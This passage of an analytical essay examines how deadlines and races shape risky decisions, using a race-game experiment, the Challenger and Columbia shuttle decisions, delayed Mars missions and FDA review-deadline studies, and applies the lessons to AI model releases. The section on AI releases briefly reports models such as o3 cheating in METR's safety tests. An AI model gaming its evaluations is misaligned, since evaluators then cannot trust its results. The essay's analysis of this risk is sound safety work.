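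The rules also give trailing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. A player too far behind to win earns 1.4 ECUs more per round by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk, because a setback affects only winners. By contrast, for a player sure to win a nine-round race with the 60% maximum, one more Unsafe choice adds almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing over 100 ECUs. Some trailing players may have chosen Unsafe to catch up, while others may have given up on the prize and taken the extra pay.

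With the 90% maximum, losing can be better than tying. If a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same can expect only 6.8 ECUs. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, keeps every round's pay and earns about 16.6. This may partly explain why players chose Unsafe so often in the most dangerous version of the game. It also limits the comparison with AI companies, because a trailing company that releases a dangerous model can still face lawsuits and lose customers.

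### Hurry and last chances

Players in the AI race had two minutes for each choice, so they were not in much of a hurry. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) directly tested the effect of hurrying in four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and a coin flip, such as losing €5 for sure or taking an even chance of losing €10 or nothing. Some had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering.

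When people could win money, those under time pressure gambled less often than those who had to wait (61% of the time versus 67%). When people could lose money, those under time pressure gambled more often (53% versus 46%). The result for losses held in all four experiments, but the result for gains did not appear in the last one. People under time pressure were also less consistent from one question to the next.

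The last experiment included a group that was neither hurried nor made to wait. For losses, this group gambled 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, while those who had to wait gambled 40% of the time. The compulsory wait therefore seems to have caused the difference by making people more cautious than usual. This is mildly encouraging for rules that force a pause before a decision, though a 20-second wait is much shorter than six weeks.

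Other experiments have had mixed results. Kirchler and colleagues discuss two smaller experiments by Kocher and others, in which a four-second limit made people gamble less over losses and had no effect on gains. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, found the same pattern as the larger study, but their first experiment had only 26 usable participants. They also cite an analysis of forty years of research in which the effect of time pressure varied with the task and with whether people saw the outcomes as gains or losses. If that applies to companies, a hurried manager who sees a missed launch as a certain loss may gamble on releasing the model, while one who wants to protect a successful product may become more careful.

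A known last chance is a closer parallel to a closing window of opportunity. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated to Gain*, had 72 students bet up to five tokens on each of 11 rolls of a die, and told only half of them how many rolls there would be. In the last round, the informed students bet an average of 1.31 tokens, while the others bet 0.69. The two groups did not differ significantly in any earlier round. In *Longshot or Favorite*, participants who knew the end was near also preferred riskier options in the last round, even when a safe option was available.

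The last roll had the same odds as all the others, so knowing it was the last gave the students little reason to bet more. But people sometimes have a good reason to take risks as their chances run out. In *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition* (Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth, 2014), 18 people had eight choices in which to reach a target score, and they lost all their points if they missed it. The more points they needed per remaining choice, the more often they took the riskier option. That was often sensible, because safe choices alone could leave them short.

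These experiments agree with the AI race experiment in that circumstances affected how much risk people took, but they do not confirm its finding about rivals, because nobody in them was racing anyone. They suggest that when a company is near the end of a window of opportunity, some of its extra willingness to take risks could be reasonable and some could come simply from knowing that this is the last chance.

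### From online players to company boards

These results may not apply to AI executives, who are experienced and play for far more than £2, but experience does not necessarily make people less sensitive to rivals. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students in investment tasks. Merely seeing a ranking led professionals who were behind to take more risk, whereas students responded only when there were prizes for doing well. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) found that publicly announcing the winners or losers had little effect on professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk for their own satisfaction. Experiments on students may therefore underestimate how much executives mind being second.

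Pressure from rivals doesn't always make decisions worse. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) studies bench-press competitions, where lifters choose the weight they will attempt. Pressure from rivals led lifters to try heavier weights on average. In simulations without that pressure, many lifters chose lighter weights and succeeded less often. But a lifter who attempts too much mostly hurts his own result.

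Players in the AI race also bore all the risk themselves, whereas a board deciding whether to release a model that could help criminals is mostly risking harm to other people. That could make board members more reckless than the players, or more careful if they feel responsible for strangers or fear a public scandal, and the experiment cannot show which. Because the players saw their exact risk on the screen, the game could show people accepting more risk, but not whether a deadline would lead them to cut tests short or interpret ambiguous results generously.

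Boards also discuss decisions for weeks with lawyers and safety staff, and any member can object. A group may catch a mistake that one anonymous player would make in two minutes, or it may talk itself into a launch that most members privately doubt. The 56% rate of Unsafe choices is therefore almost no evidence of how often companies take dangerous risks. The finding that people respond to a rival's risk-taking is more likely to apply to companies, because it doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Companies sometimes resist that pressure, though. Anthropic, for example, confirmed its training delay after Google had released a strong competing model.

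A more informative experiment would use small teams of experienced managers, put a bystander's money at risk, and give some teams a fixed last round and others no set end. It should also let teams stand still. In the existing game, even the Safe choice moves a player forward, so no player can pause as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run.

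## Spacecraft launches with the next chance a day or two years away

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger over engineers' objections, although it could usually try a shuttle launch again within a day or so. It has also twice held back a Mars mission and accepted a much longer wait. A spacecraft bound for Mars has a few weeks in which to leave, and the planets are not in suitable positions again for about 26 months. These cases are only a rough test, but they suggest that people don't weigh only the value lost by waiting. If they did, they would take their greatest risks when the next opportunity was furthest away.

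### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at that hour. The forecast alarmed engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' steel segments against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent each joint slightly open, and the rubber had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the first ring sealed late, gas might reach the second after the joint had opened too far for that ring to work.

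The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. In a telephone conference at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch. In a second conference at 8:45, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

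Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected. George Hardy said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with a sketch and photographs of soot from earlier flights. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said it was time for a management decision. According to Boisjoly, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". At about 11 p.m., Thiokol recommended launching.

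The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the dispute. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they would have waited if they had known. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

### How a short delay came to look long

NASA had just postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds, so another day's delay would not have been unusual. But Mulloy was thinking about a rule that would apply to every later flight. He told the commission that with a 53°F minimum, NASA might not have been able to launch until April. He was exaggerating, since all 24 earlier flights had met that limit, including one in January 1985 and one earlier in January 1986.

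The wider schedule added to the pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission concluded that commitments to customers had created pressure to launch often and on time, and that this may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for this particular launch. No evidence supported a rumour that the White House wanted the crew in orbit for the president's State of the Union address.

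The costs strongly favoured delaying Challenger's launch. Endeavour, the shuttle NASA built to replace Challenger, cost about $1.7 billion. At a hypothetical cost of $1 million, a day's delay would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing the shuttle by just 0.06 percentage points, even without counting the crew's lives. Launching led to a far longer delay. Logsdon's *Return to Flight* recounts that the next shuttle did not fly for 32 months.

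### Who had to prove what

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it, and he changed his recommendation.

Engineers could not have met that demand even with perfect knowledge of the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that an engineer who claimed to prove that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. A launch can be far too dangerous even if each part will probably work. So when the evidence is thin, the decision depends heavily on which side has to supply the proof.

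Earlier flights also showed a clearer link between cold and O-ring damage than managers had seen. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damage, and found no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. All these flights had returned safely, so the figures were evidence of a risk of damage, not necessarily of disaster, but they gave no support for launching in much colder weather than ever before.

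Something similar happened over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that morning that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation to stop. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

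The favourable reading of evidence is the clearest of the three effects of a deadline here. Thiokol had no important test results at 11 p.m. that it had lacked at 8:45. It is harder to say that NASA lowered a standard, because it had no launch rule for joint temperature. It did have a limit for the weather at sea, where ships recovered the boosters. The forecast was outside that limit, but it was only advisory and the managers went ahead.

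### Go fever and warnings that became normal

People in spaceflight use the term "go fever" for a team's growing eagerness to launch as the date approaches, which leads its members to play down problems they would have taken seriously earlier. Thiokol's half-hour reversal fits this description, but go fever does not explain why the boosters were still flying with a joint that had been causing problems for years.

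No one had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded one by 0.053 inches. In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup, so a failure of the first could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued. By March 1984, NASA was willing to accept erosion of up to 0.090 inches because a test seal had held with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches. Marshall then placed a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for six flights in a row.

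The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article from an aviation consultancy, discusses her 1996 book on the disaster. Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had analysed each new sign of damage, judged the risk acceptable under their own procedures, and used that judgment as the starting point for the next analysis. Over several years, they came to expect damage they had first treated as a warning. In her view, the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

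Past success is weak evidence that the next launch will be safe. After 24 flights without a loss, the chance of loss on each flight could still be nearly 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one round learns little about the next.

The two explanations call for different remedies. An extra day, or a decision-maker with no stake in the date, might prevent go fever. Neither would do much about a risk that everyone involved had sincerely come to accept. Go fever and this acceptance of risk probably both contributed to the Challenger accident. Years of tolerated damage help explain why Marshall's managers were so surprised by Thiokol's objection, and the coming launch helps explain why Thiokol dropped it so quickly.

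### Columbia and the space station date

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

NASA was then working towards a launch on 19 February 2004 that would carry Node 2, a connecting module, to the International Space Station. To meet that date, it would have needed ten flights in 16 months. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described intense schedule pressure and called the delivery date an "artificial requirement". The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation after the station ran over budget, and the agency's new leaders saw an on-time launch as proof that their approach worked. According to a passage from the board quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), suggestions that the date would be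 hard to meet "were brushed aside".

Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. Accounts of a launch that come only from executives may therefore understate the pressure. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia* (2003), a reporter asked NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, whether he felt accountable because he had so often mentioned the February date, and he answered, "Absolutely".

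Columbia was on a research flight that did not visit the station, so the launch date for Node 2 affected it only indirectly. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Declaring it a safety problem could have grounded the fleet and delayed Node 2. During the flight, engineers requested images of the wing three times, but managers did not obtain any. The board found that the engineers, like Thiokol's, had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It is uncertain whether images would have saved the crew, and the documents cannot establish what managers would have done without the launch date. Node 2 flew in October 2007.

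### Three Mars missions that missed their windows

InSight was a NASA lander designed to detect quakes on Mars. Its main instrument, a French seismometer sensitive to movements the size of an atom, worked only in a vacuum. Technicians repaired one leak in 2015, but another appeared. Two weeks before Christmas, the head of the French space agency still expected to ship the instrument in early January, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Leaky seal postpones launch of NASA's next Mars lander*. On 21 December the seal failed again in a test at −45°C, and the next day NASA cancelled the launch planned for March 2016.

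NASA had already spent $525 million of InSight's $675 million budget, according to International Business Times' *NASA InSight Mars Mission Suspended From 2016, May Launch In 2018*. The repair and delay eventually added about $154 million. But launching on schedule would have sent a lander to Mars with a main instrument that didn't work. AFP's *NASA suspends March launch of InSight mission to Mars* (2015) quoted John Grunsfeld, NASA's head of science, saying he was glad to have found the leak on Earth and not on the way to Mars. InSight launched in May 2018 and later recorded hundreds of marsquakes.

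The decision about the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that carried the Curiosity rover, was less obvious because nothing had conclusively failed. *More details on the delay of Mars Science Laboratory* (Lakdawalla, 2008) reports that the rover's motors and gearboxes were late and that engineers had not yet begun testing how long they would last. A delay of a few months would probably have been enough, but in December 2008 NASA moved the launch from October 2009 to late 2011. JPL's *Next NASA Mars Mission Rescheduled for 2011* (2008) quotes a promise from the announcement: "We will not lessen our standards for testing."

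NASA had first tried to keep the 2009 launch date. *Mars Science Laboratory Delayed to 2011* recounts that a review earlier in 2008 gave the launch a solid chance if the agency extended the launch period and spent more money, and that NASA did extend the period. This was not enough, and Harwood (2008), in *NASA delays Mars Science Laboratory launch to 2011*, put the extra cost of the delay at about $400 million on top of $1.88 billion. If replacing a failed rover would have cost as much as building it, the delay paid for itself only if it reduced the chance of failure by at least 21 percentage points. NASA may have thought the untested motors were that risky, or it may have valued the science and its reputation well above the price of the hardware.

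The European Space Agency (ESA) faced a similar choice with ExoMars, a joint mission with Russia to land the Rosalind Franklin rover. Both main parachutes suffered critical damage in high-altitude tests in 2019. ESA's *ExoMars rover upgrades and parachute tests* described six later ground tests in which the parachutes came out of their bags cleanly. These results were encouraging, but ground tests could not replace another high-altitude drop. The electronics also needed work, and the pandemic had begun to restrict travel. On 12 March 2020, ESA and its Russian partner announced that they would skip that summer's launch window (*ExoMars to take off for the Red Planet in 2022*, 2020). They had taken account of recommendations from European and Russian inspectors general, so people outside the project team had a part in the decision.

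This delay grew far beyond two years. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ESA ended the partnership that year, and it now plans to launch the rover in 2028. Planners in 2020 could hardly have foreseen the war. The decision to delay was still not wrong, because a lander with torn parachutes would have crashed, but it shows that a delay can do more harm than planners expect.

### Does a longer wait make people reckless?

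| Mission | Wait for another chance | Problem | Notice before the planned launch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | hours or days | cold O-rings, danger hard to quantify | one evening | launch |
| Columbia, 2003 | probably days or weeks | foam strikes on earlier flights | years | launch |
| Mars Science Laboratory, 2009 | about 26 months | motors not yet tested for long life | ten months | wait |
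| InSight, 2016 | at least 26 months | leaking instrument | ten weeks | wait |
| ExoMars, 2020 | about 26 months | parachutes and electronics | four months | wait |

The pattern is the opposite of what a simple theory of scarcity would predict. The launches also differed in several other ways, so the pattern doesn't show that long waits make people careful.

InSight's instrument failed a test with a clear pass mark, whereas Thiokol's engineers were extrapolating from a few sooty joints. The Mars teams had at least ten weeks to decide, rather than one night. They also had to show that their spacecraft were ready, so an unfinished test counted against launching. Each Mars spacecraft was close to unique, so nobody could cite 24 earlier flights with the same defect as a reason to launch, as shuttle managers could.

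The risk to the decision-makers' own mission explains less than it might seem to. NASA would have lost its rover if the motors had failed, but it also lost its shuttles and their astronauts. Marshall's managers had every reason to want Challenger to succeed, and they launched because they thought it would. Thiokol also had a customer to please, and the commission concluded that it changed its recommendation for that reason.

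Long waits did increase the pressure in other cases. Before the Challenger accident, NASA was preparing to carry two spacecraft into orbit on crewed flights in May 1986, each with a Centaur, a booster full of volatile liquid fuel. Missing the window meant waiting a year. The commission found that, because of the rush, NASA had not approved safety improvements for these two boosters that were planned for a later military version. After the accident, NASA allotted more than $75 million to add them.

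Some Mars missions have also been incautious. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because a false signal shut off the engines too early. A review in 2000 blamed the project's fixed launch date, budget and scientific goals, which left engineers with little to cut except safety margins.

The choice of cases could make a long wait look either dangerous or harmless. Disasters also produce inquiries with hundreds of pages of testimony, while a launch that succeeded despite an engineer's doubts may leave hardly any record. A few famous launches can show how a deadline distorts a decision, but not how often this happens. To find that out, researchers need many comparable decisions with known dates, such as those made by drug regulators.

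### What carries over to AI releases

AI companies now release models so often that the releases resemble shuttle launches more than Mars missions. Companies lose less by delaying any one release, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but people also have more chances to get used to a warning. If one model after another cheats in METR's tests, as o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, and each release passes without a disaster, cheating may start to look normal. A safety threshold can guard against this only if the company compares each model's results with the threshold rather than with the previous model's results.

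The question of who bears the burden of proof also applies to AI releases. Marshall's managers wanted proof of danger before they would delay the launch, whereas OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra without waiting for such proof. Outside testers can be in a weak position like Thiokol's, because they depend on AI companies for access and may hesitate to press an objection they can't quantify.

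Other features of space launches do not apply to AI releases. A rocket cannot return to the pad after its solid boosters ignite, whereas a developer can stage a release and usually reverse it. The date of a Mars window also doesn't depend on competitors. Three other missions launched in the 2020 window, and ESA lost no customers to them by waiting. An AI developer can set its own release date, but may lose its lead by delaying.

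Spacecraft launches and AI releases differ most in who suffers from a failure. If a Mars lander crashes, its builders lose years of their own work, and the public usually knows within hours. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms people outside the company, and investigators may never trace the harm to the model. NASA's caution with its own rovers is therefore a poor guide to how careful a company will be with other people's safety.

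## Drug approvals under review deadlines

Drug regulators make many similar decisions on known dates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives between 100 and 150 applications for new drugs each year (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). After an approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, the FDA adds warnings to some labels, and companies take some drugs off the market. Researchers can therefore check whether drugs approved just before a deadline later caused more harm than others.

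### A target date with money attached

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency would aim to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for others, cut to ten after 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* put the average review at 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

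No law compels the FDA to meet these dates, but Congress has to renew the fees every few years, and a slow agency could lose tens of millions of dollars. The deadlines are therefore more flexible than a Mars launch window but less flexible than most dates an AI company sets for itself. They apply to a decision, so the FDA can meet its target by turning a drug down and telling the company what is missing.

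The target dates clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008 and estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. For priority drugs after 1992, this chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Earlier priority drugs show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did.

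Once a drug's review deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the 90% target, so the FDA has less reason to hurry. But it could still approve the drug as soon as the next day.

### The 2008 study and its correction

In March 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved earlier or later. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons and new black-box warnings, which are the most serious warnings on American drug labels.

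The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the FDA's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse approval.

Carpenter admitted in July that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA had missed many too. The corrected figures appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost 5:1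 to 3:1.

These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 did not belong there, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. A disagreement over how to classify a few drugs could therefore change the result, which helps explain why two teams could reach different conclusions from the same agency's records.

They may also have disagreed about what counts as a deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, only 28% of approvals came then. One possible reason is that his team used the deadline for the first round of review, whereas a company that resubmits a drug after a refusal gets a new deadline.

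### The later analysis

The 2012 paper extended the comparison to 337 drugs and controlled for each drug's priority status, the disease it treats, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, the company's experience and the year of application. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
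| New black-box warning | odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Some form or dose discontinued | odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 5% of other drugs receive a new black-box warning, odds 3.3 times as high mean that about 15% of drugs approved near the deadline do. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the interval for withdrawals is very wide and the estimate of 6.9 is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Because the sample overlaps heavily with the earlier one, the paper is a more careful analysis of much the same evidence rather than an independent confirmation.

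FDA economists objected again in *Time Enough for Safety*, where Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious differences between drugs. Using their own data and controls, they found a link that was neither robust nor statistically significant. They had an interest in clearing their employer, but Carpenter had already conceded some mistakes. Because there were so few serious problems to count, their result doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

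Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992 do not settle whether deadlines lead to worse decisions. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, including the FDA's Clark Nardinelli, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. Another study found more warnings and withdrawals among the later drugs, according to PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. Both studies concern the whole system of fees, extra staff and faster reviews, which could have left average safety unchanged and still produced worse decisions in the last weeks before a deadline.

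### Haste or harder cases

Drugs approved near a deadline might turn out worse even if nobody rushed. The FDA can approve a straightforward drug early, while a drug with ambiguous trial results takes until the last month. If drugs with ambiguous results are also more dangerous, the drugs approved near the deadline will have more safety problems.

This sorting could in principle explain all of the corrected result. Suppose a third of drugs are hard cases with a 16% chance of a serious problem, and other drugs have a 4% chance. If hard cases made up nine in ten drugs approved near the deadline but only one in ten drugs approved at other times, the rates of serious problems would be 14.8% and 5.2%, almost exactly what Carpenter found.

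But the sorting would have to be very strong, which is unlikely because the comparison group includes drugs that missed the deadline, and those should be among the hardest cases. The extra time may have helped the FDA catch their faults, which would support the explanation based on haste. Or the FDA may have sent the drugs back and the worst of them never returned, which would make those eventually approved look safer.

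Carpenter and colleagues can rule out some differences between the groups. Priority status had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes once they accounted for the deadline. They also matched near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when no deadline applied, and found a similar result. This is their most useful check, because a drug that needs 11 months of review should be just as hard to review with or without a deadline. They could not measure how doubtful each drug looked to its reviewers, and they acknowledge that no observational study can remove every hidden difference.

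### December, month ends and holidays

Cohen and colleagues studied the calendar dates of drug approvals, which should depend less on how difficult each case was. A hard case may take longer to review, but there is no obvious reason why it should end in December. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014.

December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. The Asian result is a little hard to interpret because it includes Japan, which moved its new year to 1 January in the nineteenth century.

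Official targets do not explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's financial year does not explain it either, because it ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a break. In years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs before December, they approved more in that month.

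The researchers then counted reports of suspected harm, which exist in usable form only for the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The estimate is about 23% for the United States (95% interval roughly zero to 51%) and 18% for the European Union (6% to 32%). Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States but only 8% more in the European Union.

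These intervals may be too narrow, because a drug for three diseases appears three times in the data and the researchers grouped entries by disease, not by drug, when calculating the standard errors. Reports of harm are also a crude measure. Many side effects go unreported, a report does not prove that the drug was to blame, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. The American result held when the researchers controlled for the size of each drug's market, but they had no such check for Europe.

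They tested in several ways whether the December drugs were harder cases. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also did not seem to be saving their worst drugs for a busy month. Drugs with an official target date in December had, if anything, slightly fewer reports of harm. The higher number of reports appears only among drugs that regulators actually approved in December.

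This is better evidence of haste than the studies of official deadlines provide, though reviewers still chose which files to finish before the holiday. They might have approved doubtful drugs that they would otherwise have rejected, or set difficult files aside in ways that the measures of novelty don't capture. The dates of rejections would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers did not have them.

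### What a rushed reviewer might do differently

A rushed approval could lead to more harm because reviewers relied on less evidence, applied a lower standard or interpreted the evidence more favourably. A review deadline can reduce how much of the evidence reviewers examine and how much advice they seek, but it does not shorten the main trials, which a company finishes before it applies. An application can reach 100,000 pages, and the FDA often settles the label's warnings and doses in the last weeks of the review.

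Some direct evidence points to this kind of loss. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult advisers and about rushing to finish labels. After 1992, the agency was also less likely to put a drug before an outside advisory committee. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline seem to have gone before a committee less often than other drugs, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

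A lower standard is plausible because approvals are easier to count than mistakes. Politicians and journalists judge regulators partly by the number of new drugs, while the harm from a bad one may take years to emerge. That could lead a busy reviewer to approve a doubtful drug. It could equally lead the reviewer to read an ambiguous result as reassuring while believing the standard hadn't changed. The approval dates and the later harm could look the same in both cases. A black-box warning often means that the drug deserved approval with a better label, which fits a rushed review better than a lower standard.

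FDA officials dispute that more careful review would have helped. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that priority drugs and drugs with an initial black-box warning were more likely to have serious problems later, but that other easily quantified information from the review generally did not predict such problems. They concluded that these problems might be unavoidable with current data. This is a good reason not to assume that every later withdrawal resulted from a mistake in the review, but an experienced reviewer may notice something in a patient's file that is hard to quantify.

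### Patients who wait and patients who are harmed

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that the harm amounts to 1,400 deaths a year. Regulators in the United States and the European Union approve an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reports of harm, so an extra 20% comes to about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death. Under other assumptions, the estimate is as high as 9,000 deaths a year. All of these estimates assume that haste caused the extra reports and that the drugs caused the deaths.

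Cohen and colleagues could not observe how much the same drugs helped patients, so they could not say whether faster approval does more harm than good. Suppose the FDA approves ten drugs a year just before their deadlines, and each would save 300 lives a year. Reviewing each for two more months would lead to 500 more deaths. If the extra time removed the whole ten-point gap in Carpenter's corrected figures, it would prevent one serious safety problem a year. The delay would save lives overall only if that problem would have killed more than 500 people. If existing treatments are nearly as good and each new drug saves only 30 more lives a year, that threshold falls to 50 deaths.

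The case for quick approval is much stronger for the first treatment of a fatal disease than for another painkiller. Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved close to its deadline, came off the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. According to PNHP, very few of 32 drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had offered clearly unique benefits when the FDA approved them. Waiting longer for most of those drugs would have done patients little harm, though reviewers could not have known in advance which drugs would be withdrawn.

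Even if regulators are generally too cautious, being less cautious only in December makes no sense. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could re-examine any drug they approve in the year-end rush in January, before it goes on sale. They also propose limiting each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. In the United States that limit would often have no effect, because December's total is usually just under twice the average.

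### Soft dates at AI companies

The December results suggest that a date can distort decisions even if nobody enforces it. Regulators face no official penalty for approving a drug on 5 January instead of 30 December, yet approvals cluster before the holiday. Staff at an AI company that calls its launch date flexible may still want to finish before a conference, the end of a quarter or a long weekend, and removing a contractual deadline would not remove that pressure.

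AI developers probably face more deadline pressure than the FDA does. The FDA relies on industry fees but earns nothing from a drug's sales, whereas an AI company sells the model it judges. Drug reviewers also start with results from human trials that typically last five to ten years. Outside testers of AI models usually have one to four weeks, so rushing a test can lose a large part of the available evidence.

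A second review after a rushed release could work if the developer can still switch the model off. A drug company can likewise stop selling a drug, though patients who have taken it may already have been harmed. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, any second review has to come before the release because the weights can't be recalled.
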